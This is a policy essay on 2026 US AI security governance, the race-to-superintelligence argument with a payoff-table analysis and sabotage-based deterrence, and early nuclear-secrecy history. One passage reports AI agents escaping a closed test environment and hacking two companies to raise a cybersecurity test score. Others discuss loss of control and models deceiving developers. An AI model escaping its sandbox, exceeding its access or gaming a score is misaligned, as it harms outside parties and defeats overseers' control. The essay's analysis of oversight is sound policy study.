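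An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), and his former AI adviser David Sacks dropped his opposition once officials shortened the period. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the change, arguing that companies now replace their models in less than 90 days.

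Under its final clause, the section does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. So the NSA's director can classify a model as covered, but the order gives him no power to stop its release.

It also gave the agencies no new money, so they must pay for the work from existing budgets. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, pointed out that CISA, one of the three agencies in charge, had lost a third of its staff, had no Senate-confirmed leader, and faced a proposed cut of another $700 million. Making security agencies responsible for a risk brings expertise and resources only if the agencies have them to spare.

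### Why the Congressional Research Service saw a shift

In July, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which prepares neutral briefings for Congress, described the order as part of "an apparent shift" from AI safety to AI security, citing the order's focus on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The CRS's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives "encoding alignment with human values" as an example of safety, the concern of Biden's order, and protecting AI from cyberattacks as an example of security.

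The change was less sharp than these examples suggest. Biden's order also dealt with hacking and weapons, and CRS noted that some of the tasks in the two orders are similar. Trump's order is mostly about defending against attackers who have AI, rather than protecting AI from attackers. Many people would call this misuse risk a safety problem.

CRS is right that the government's attention had narrowed. Under Biden's order, a model could cause concern because of its knowledge of pathogens or because it might evade human control. Trump's order covers a model only if it is skilled enough at hacking, so one that was poor at hacking but very good at deceiving its developers would not be covered.

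Control did come up three days later, on 5 June, when Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is meant to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. CRS quotes its requirement that the systems they adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Researchers who worry about loss of control want the same qualities, but the memorandum requires them because soldiers and analysts need tools that follow instructions, and it applies only to systems the government uses. It also directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to work with companies on protecting data centres and advanced models, which fits CRS's idea of security better than the executive order does.

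### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the new order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Journal* also reported that CAISI would probably go on testing and sharing its findings within government, and that some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman did not deny the report and said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

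There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy. According to the *Journal*, officials increasingly feared that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report comparing how much models help with each kind of attack could show attackers which one to use. That is a reason to remove the dangerous passages, but halting all reports also hides findings that would help only defenders and prevents other researchers from checking whether CAISI's tests are any good.

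Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and had no complaint about its new role. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published results help everyone who tests AI. He added that they help the United States compete with China, since CAISI had warned American businesses away from models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek by publishing evidence of their security weaknesses. Budd used rivalry with China to argue for openness, so treating AI as a security matter doesn't always lead to secrecy.

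Outsiders can still learn something about the government's work on chemical risks from a contractor's announcement. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of how much AI models help people with chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses, and reported results for roughly 30 leading models. Scale developed the test with the institute under a partnership that predates the renaming. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale withholds the test data so that developers can't train their models on it.

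### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration took two models off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, told Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public the same week. The Brennan Center reported that another company had apparently warned the bureau of a loophole that foreign adversaries might exploit to get around the models' limits on finding software flaws.

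American law counts showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no easy way to tell which of its users were foreign, so the public lost access to both models. Access was restored on 1 July.

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the political-risk firm Stratfor, described the first users as entities vetted by the federal government. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the company for a broad release.

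Neither case followed the executive order's procedure very closely. The classified benchmark was not due until August, and the restrictions on Anthropic came from a bureau of the Commerce Department, which the order had given only an advisory role. Anthropic was also fighting the Defense Department in court over military uses of its models. Some people suspected that the dispute had influenced the restrictions, but the administration's allies denied it.

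### Is this licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argued that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." It said companies will treat every request as an order now that they have seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative technology think tank, similarly called the arrangement an involuntary system of pre-approval. Its writer had predicted this when Trump signed the order and felt that events in June had proved him right.

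The order's text points the other way, since it states plainly that its section on frontier models does not authorise licensing. The events of June did not strictly contradict this clause, although the Center for American Progress called them a "stark contradiction" of it. The clause covers only that section, and a later provision leaves the departments' other legal powers intact, including export control. The government could therefore use those powers to block a model and still comply with the clause.

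In the summer of 2026, AI companies seem to have started consulting the government before releasing models, even though no license was required, because officials might intervene without explanation. "Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of how GPT-5.6 reached the public, but it goes too far as a description of the whole system. The evidence is two episodes two weeks apart, both prompted by unusually strong hacking abilities, and nothing shows that a company with a less alarming model would have to ask anyone first.

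In some ways a real licensing law would constrain the government more, because it would normally contain published criteria, deadlines and a right to appeal. Four days before the Anthropic restrictions, Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, warned that the executive order relied on broad presidential discretion and avoided ordinary rule-making and the courts. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had laid the groundwork for a workable system and regretted only that it wasn't mandatory. A week later the government showed that it could compel a company anyway, though without the safeguards a mandatory system would need.

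The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, which makes all this harder to judge. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed questions in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that nobody outside could answer: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters in London, where AISI had lost access to new American models for 17 days.

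Conner warned in an earlier article that the government could, for example, treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and give it an advanced model before an election while the Democrats waited, and that the public might never find out. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. Conner also conceded that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. The article's proposal was for Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, provided that they disclose the decision and a court can review it.

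### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

In the autumn of 2026 CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name reflects a change in government terminology, not a turn to studying superintelligence in the usual sense of AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. On 29 September Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that applies across the government (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). A day later NIST updated its general web page on AI, first published in 2017 and now titled *Super intelligence*.

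A change in who manages the institute was more important. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross (summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute, according to a Commerce Department official. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and wanted the institute's leaders closer to the president's staff who make decisions about AI.

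If the move went ahead as reported, the civilian department that founded the institute lost much of its control over it. "White House control" describes the change better than "security control", because both new managers answer to the president and one of them comes from the science side. Cairncross is responsible for cyber defence and took part in the decision to halt publication, while Kratsios runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

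The body above them is more focused on security. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a name that again refers to AI in general. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, would lead it. Members include the vice-president, the defence secretary and the Treasury secretary. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that they have 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and work out the federal government's responsibilities. The group adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

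This gives an intelligence chief a leading role in saying what the danger is. Clayton's background is in finance, not intelligence. He once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets.

### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September, also uses methods familiar from financial regulation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, which investors have long relied on to keep company accounts accurate. All of the commitments are voluntary, and at first they had no dates.

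On 3 December the task force met the companies and agreed on some commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to have independent board members meet to review whether it has kept its promises.

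The controls address loss of control more directly than anything in Executive Order 14409. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they must "monitor the alignment of models" in critical areas and keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Alignment here means that a model does what the people responsible for it intend. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) had also mentioned protection against unintended access to systems when the companies signed.

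A task force under the director of national intelligence is now asking companies to watch for loss of control, the danger that had dropped out of Lutnick's list and the June order. Anyone who expects security institutions to ignore this danger has to explain the request. One possible explanation is that a model breaking into computers looks much the same to security officials whether or not a criminal directed it. That would make this form of loss of control the easiest for them to take seriously. The accord does not show that they would take the same interest in a model that misleads its developers without hacking anything.

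The companies will also do most of the work themselves. They choose and pay their auditors, and neither the NSA nor CAISSI has a stated role in the audits. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but there is none for finishing the audit.

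## The argument that states must race to superintelligence

The race argument holds that a state must reach superintelligence first because a rival would otherwise gain a decisive advantage. Superintelligence here has its usual sense, not the American government's new one. The argument is a specific form of the belief, now common in the United States, that the country is racing China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as one sign of this belief, though Trump's task force also asked AI companies in December 2026 to watch for loss of control.

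Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to put security institutions in charge of AI. A project that will decide which state dominates the world needs guards and secrecy, and each month spent on safety work may look like a month's advantage for the enemy. Yet some of the argument's best-known proponents came from the AI industry, not from armies or intelligence agencies.

### The steps of the argument

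The argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence is near, probably years away and not decades.
2. The first state to build it will gain a decisive advantage over the others.
3. A rival, in practice China, is racing for it or soon will be.
4. Leading is safer than agreeing with the rival to wait.

Someone could accept the first three and still conclude that both states should stop, so the case for racing depends on the fourth.

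Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put all four together in June 2024 in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks as Iraq but a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead would probably defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find an enemy's submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.

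He wrote that he did "not know the intentions" of the Chinese Communist Party, and he did not claim that China was already racing, but he expected the party to make an extraordinary effort once it understood what was at stake. He thought China could then build more power stations than the United States and steal the best algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories.

On the fourth premise, Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain by cheating. He argued, however, that a country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could "cash in" part of its lead, for instance by stopping for six months to make sure it could control its systems. Once the United States was certain to win, he wrote, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not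 to interfere in its affairs if China accepted safety rules.

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The recommendation was not binding, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea had not yet had much influence on American military or industrial policy. Most politicians wanted a general lead in technology, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

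### How near, and how decisive?

Aschenbrenner expected AGI as soon as 2027, far earlier than most experts did. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts put the chance at 50% that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted at the time of Aschenbrenner's forecast that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

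Expert estimates have since moved towards his. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The AI Security Institute's directors gave Burnham a similar warning in November. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essay with later events and found it more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The first premise is therefore better supported than it was in 2024, although superintelligence is a different milestone from AGI and might take much longer.

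For the second premise to hold, Katzke and Futerman point out, the military improvement would have to come suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. It would also have to overcome nuclear weapons, since a state that can still destroy American cities is not defenseless. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence could do this, because countermeasures might protect submarines and missile launchers even from a very clever attacker. Others reply that nobody can say what a mind far beyond ours could do. That reply supports neither side, since it leaves a decisive advantage possible without showing that it is likely.

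Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the idea that a lead would last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence that ideas and techniques spread fast, though scores also converge when two systems approach the maximum score on the same test. Aschenbrenner could answer that a lead of a few months would be enough if AI had begun to improve itself quickly, but he considered a lead that short too tight for safety.

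### Is China racing?

Katzke and Futerman give a simple example of how much the decision to race depends on the rival's plans. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it, because 10% is the smaller risk. If better intelligence on China reduced the 20% to 5%, the same officials with the same values would wait.

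Rendall and colleagues find little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes, and China's public statements and behaviour do not suggest that it is trying to get there before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government fears that regulation will help China. Abiri cites OpenAI's March 2025 warning to American officials about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" as an example.

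The main evidence on the other side comes from Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used this to argue that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Wu's announcement shows that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but not that the Chinese state has organised a race for it, just as OpenAI's ambitions in 2024 didn't show that the US government had organised one.

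Rendall and colleagues rely mainly on Western observers of China, and a secret programme would not appear in public statements. But such a programme would be hard to hide completely, because training the largest models takes huge data centres and a lot of electricity, which other countries can monitor. The American government has not behaved as if it were certain of a race either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and in September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

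On this evidence, China competes hard in AI, but nobody has shown that its government is racing to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's forecast that it would start once it understood the stakes could still come true. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race might persuade it to start, in which case asserting the third premise would have helped make it true.

### A lead as a safety margin

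Katzke and Futerman accept the premises about a decisive advantage and well-informed rivals for the sake of argument, and then ask what would follow. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, Chinese leaders would have every reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, by sabotage or even by war. The United States could avoid that danger in three ways:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race.
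- The United States might hide its progress, which is unlikely given the size of the buildings and the power they use.
- China might hold back because it thought it could win, but this requires a close race with no time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American secrets, the United States loses its lead, but if China can't, it has more reason to attack. Aschenbrenner wanted much tighter security at American laboratories to protect the lead. On this account, that security would make theft less likely but an attack more likely.

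The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. A sudden leap past every other military leaves researchers little time to learn how to control the system, and a system able to defeat armies could do enormous damage if they failed. Even if they succeeded, whoever controlled the system could threaten American democracy by overpowering the rest of the government. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictator would use superintelligence to make his rule permanent, but he trusted American institutions to prevent the same abuse at home.

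This objection is strongest against people who think the advantage would be overwhelming. Advocates of racing could instead claim that AI will bring a large but limited military benefit, which would give China less reason to attack and make control easier. But that would also weaken the case for racing, because falling behind for a while would not be a catastrophe.

Governments can also use a race as a reason to remove safety rules, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He rejects the three benefits people expect from it, arguing that leads vanish within months, that good rules often help companies innovate, and that weaker safeguards make it easier for enemies to obtain dangerous tools. His evidence on innovation is the least persuasive, because much of it concerns environmental rules for industries such as carmaking. His point about leads matters more here, because a government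 that drops a safeguard to gain four months may have lost that lead a year later and still lack the safeguard.

### A game with numbers

How dangerous would a race have to be before a selfish state preferred caution? Suppose two states each choose to race or to be cautious, and score the results like this:

- If both are cautious, each scores 60.
- A state that wins scores 100, and the loser scores 0. A state that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, and if both race, each wins half the time.
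- In a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, both score −200.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% when one state races and 20% when both do. A state that races against a cautious rival has a 90% chance of scoring 100 and a 10% chance of scoring −200, for an average of 70, compared with 60 if it is also cautious. If the rival races, the state averages 0 by racing and −20 by being cautious. Racing therefore gives each state a higher average whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both states race and average 0 when they could have had 60 each by being cautious.

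The table repeats the calculation for higher chances of disaster.

| Chance of disaster if one races / both race | Against a cautious rival | Against a racing rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% / 20% | Race 70, caution 60 | Race 0, caution −20 |
| 15% / 30% | Race 55, caution 60 | Race −25, caution −30 |
| 20% / 40% | Race 40, caution 60 | Race −50, caution −40 |

In the bottom row caution pays whatever the rival does, so neither state needs a treaty to hold back. In the middle row the best choice is to copy the rival. This is a trust dilemma, the game that Katzke and Futerman think best describes the choice between the United States and China. Both states prefer mutual caution, and each will race only if it expects the other to, so inspections that let each check on the other could be enough to prevent a race. (Their own payoff table seems to have two numbers the wrong way round, since as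 printed it rewards caution even against a racing rival, which contradicts their text.)

The rows differ only in the estimate of danger, not in the states' values, and a fairly small change in that estimate is enough to change whether a state should race. If its rival is cautious, racing becomes the worse choice once the chance of disaster from one racer passes about 13%. If its rival is racing, the threshold is about 17%.

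The choice also depends on how bad losing would be. Aschenbrenner feared that losing would mean permanent domination by a dictatorship, which someone might score at −100 instead of 0. With the dangers in the bottom row, caution would still be better against a cautious rival, but against a racing one, racing would now average −80 and caution −120. A state that fears defeat this much therefore needs to know what its rival is doing, and an exaggerated report about China could start a race that neither side wanted.

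Who owns the risk therefore matters in practice. Nobody can measure the chance of losing control of a machine that does not yet exist, so governments depend on the judgment of experts they trust. Specialists in controlling AI may put that chance higher than specialists in Chinese strategy, who may expect more harm from losing the race. Either group's estimate could change the government's best move, even if the rest of the calculation stayed the same.

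*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model in which the two states can differ in strength. It assumes that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure that comes from surveys of researchers and that governments may not share. In this model, too, a pause can serve each state's own interests if losing control would do enough harm. Pausing is easier to justify when winning brings a smaller advantage or when it is uncertain whether superintelligence is possible. Under some conditions, however, the leading state pauses while the weaker one keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake, which is a concern for anyone who wants the United States to slow down alone. Two of the paper's seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until people can do it safely.

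### Sabotage instead of a sprint

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its plan on the same Chinese reaction that Katzke and Futerman think makes racing dangerous. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They agree that superintelligence could decide the balance of power, and they see it as "inescapably a matter of national security". But they reject the commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project. They imagine the project as a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and open to attack. Many of the best researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not believe China would wait for the result.

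*Superintelligence Strategy* also rejects a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. In place of both, it proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, no state would try to seize sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project. Rivals could start with spying, move on to secretly corrupting a model's training, then attack power and cooling systems with computer viruses, and as a last resort bomb the data centres.

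The plan depends on sabotage staying easier than protection. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a large data centre would multiply construction time by three to five and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if projects did become hard to hack, missiles would be the only credible threat and the standoff would be much less stable. In their later paper with Rendall, they doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, at least before the danger became obvious.

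It is also hard to tell when a project has advanced far enough to justify sabotage. The same data centre can run a company's chatbot or train a system that helps to build its successor. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. Until such inspections exist, intelligence agencies would have to judge from stolen messages and satellite pictures. MAIM might slow the race, but it would give those agencies much of the authority to decide which AI research is dangerous.

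Treating AI as a security matter would not push loss of control off the agenda. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists uncontrolled AI as one of three threats to national security, alongside rival states and terrorists, and warns that officials who fear a rival may accept a greater than 10% chance of losing control. The paper uses this security framing as part of its argument against racing.

### The race against Germany

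The American atomic bomb project also began as a race. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. Their fear was reasonable, because until late in the war they had little way of knowing how far the Germans had got. But in November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Germany surrendered the following May, and the United States tested its first bomb ten weeks later.

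The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He later recalled that the reason colleagues most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. That was a serious reason, but it was different from the fear that an enemy would get the bomb first, because Japan was not about to build one.

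The Manhattan Project continued after evidence showed that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By then the project had new purposes, thousands of staff and a weapon that was nearly ready. If an AI race began because of China, evidence that China had stopped might not end it either. Secrecy would make the race harder to stop, since most people in the laboratories would have to rely on the government to tell them what the rival was doing.

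The wartime scientists were more careful about the danger, which worried some of them, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton told Oppenheimer that anything above three chances in a million was too much, and calculations put the real risk lower. They place the conversation after Germany's defeat, but it took place in 1942, when a German bomb still seemed possible. Compton believed in the race, but said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In the payoff example, a disaster would have to be scored at about −13 million instead of −200 to bring the acceptable risk down to his limit.

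### The calls to slow down in 2026

By the summer of 2026 many of the people building AI wanted a way to slow it down. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. The company paused its training for a time, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared.

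A week later, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that they wanted to be able to slow down if necessary and were not asking for an immediate halt.

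The letter addressed the fourth premise of the race argument. Aschenbrenner had dismissed agreements because he expected each side to cheat. The signatories wanted the government to help build tools that might make an agreement possible, with partners including other countries as well as other companies.

On 12 September Amodei published a plan to slow AI development, and the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed the general idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly control the pace, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry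 to act.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that the companies needed no permission from Washington to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). No law stopped them, but in the top row of the table, a competitor that slows down alone lowers its own score from 0 to −20 and leaves its rival free to race. A company in that position can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to slow down first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting him set the terms when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

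In November, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next, and that the government could block training or releases.

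Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The charge has some force against audits and assessments, which large companies can afford more easily than new ones. It is harder to judge for the waiting period, which would slow today's leading companies but could also help keep them ahead if every developer had to wait.

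The proposal keeps part of the race argument. In 2024 Amodei called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI, and in November 2026 he rejected a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Like Aschenbrenner, he wants to use some of the lead for safety, but he wants to do so earlier and to require it by law. The time available depends on China. If the American lead were eight months, three 80-day waits would use it up, unless Chinese developers waited too.

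## Who came to define nuclear danger after 1945

The claim's second premise, that security institutions took over defining nuclear danger from the scientists who first described it, is about half right. Physicists gave the public its first account of the danger in 1945, and within ten years civilian strategists working on an Air Force contract were giving a very different one. But the Army had controlled nuclear work during the war, many physicists wanted more weapons, and scientists regained a good deal of influence after 1957.

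### A danger to every country

Scientists warned of an arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to talk to the Soviet Union, then an ally, about the secret project. Churchill responded that Bohr "ought to be confined" (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021).

In June 1945 a group at the University of Chicago, led by James Franck, made the same argument in the Franck Report. They asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan, or at least to first consult its allies, including the Soviet Union. Eugene Rabinowitch, who later edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, did most of the writing. His co-authors included Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, according to the Bulletin (2024).

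After Hiroshima, scientists from the Manhattan Project formed a federation and took their case to the public. According to Alice Kimball Smith's history of the movement, *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), they mainly argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defence against it existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. If so, no country could make itself safe alone, so the scientists called for international control. In Copenhagen School terms, this was macrosecuritization, because they presented the bomb as a threat to humanity.

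They were soon proved right about the monopoly. Most experts thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected it to take about twenty. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

### Civilian control with wartime secrecy

The scientists won their first political fight, lobbying against a bill, backed by the War Department, that would have let serving officers hold the top posts in atomic energy. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the Army's bomb factories and laboratories to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. A General Advisory Committee of nine more civilians, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the commission on scientific questions.

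The armed forces kept some influence, however. The head of the Commission's weapons division had to be an officer. A Military Liaison Committee could object to any Commission action that affected defence, and the secretary of War or of the Navy could then take the objection to the president, a right of appeal that Congress did not give the scientific advisers.

The same law made nuclear information secret by default, whereas most government information is open until an official classifies it. Its category of "restricted data" covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power, except data that the Commission decided it could safely publish. Physics World quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein's observation that the law could make weapons information "born secret", whoever discovered it. In principle, a physicist who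 had never seen a government file could break the law by sharing her own calculations.

Anyone who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards, the Commission could not exchange even industrial information with other countries, including Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Nobody could work with restricted data until the FBI had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had cleared them.

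The Chicago scientists had wanted to free science from official secrecy, as Portside recounts from Smith's book. Civilians took over management, but the wartime rules remained. Scientists, as well as the Army, had helped create that secrecy. Wellerstein's history, reviewed in Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, opens with a scheme by scientists to censor themselves.

### The Baruch Plan

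In 1946, governments seriously considered international control of nuclear energy. Oppenheimer was the main author of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed a world authority that would own all uranium mines, run or oversee the dangerous plants, and license countries to use nuclear energy peacefully. He wanted the authority to control materials because he didn't think secrecy could work for long. The plan depended less on inspections than on an organisation of scientists and administrators, according to OSTI's *International control*, an American government history. If the plan had succeeded, a powerful institution would have backed the scientists' view of the danger.

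President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised earlier presidents, to lead the negotiations. Baruch added penalties for violators that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would begin destroying its bombs only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and controls afterwards. Neither side would change its position, and the Soviet Union was meanwhile building its own bomb with information stolen from Los Alamos.

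*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that Oppenheimer thought Soviet refusal was an essential part of why international control of nuclear technology failed, but he also accused American politicians of preaching openness while guarding their secrets. It would be hard to blame security institutions for the failure. Soviet leaders resisted Western inspectors for decades, so they would probably have rejected any plan with serious checks. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studied these years and found that even radical schemes of this kind can win broad support.

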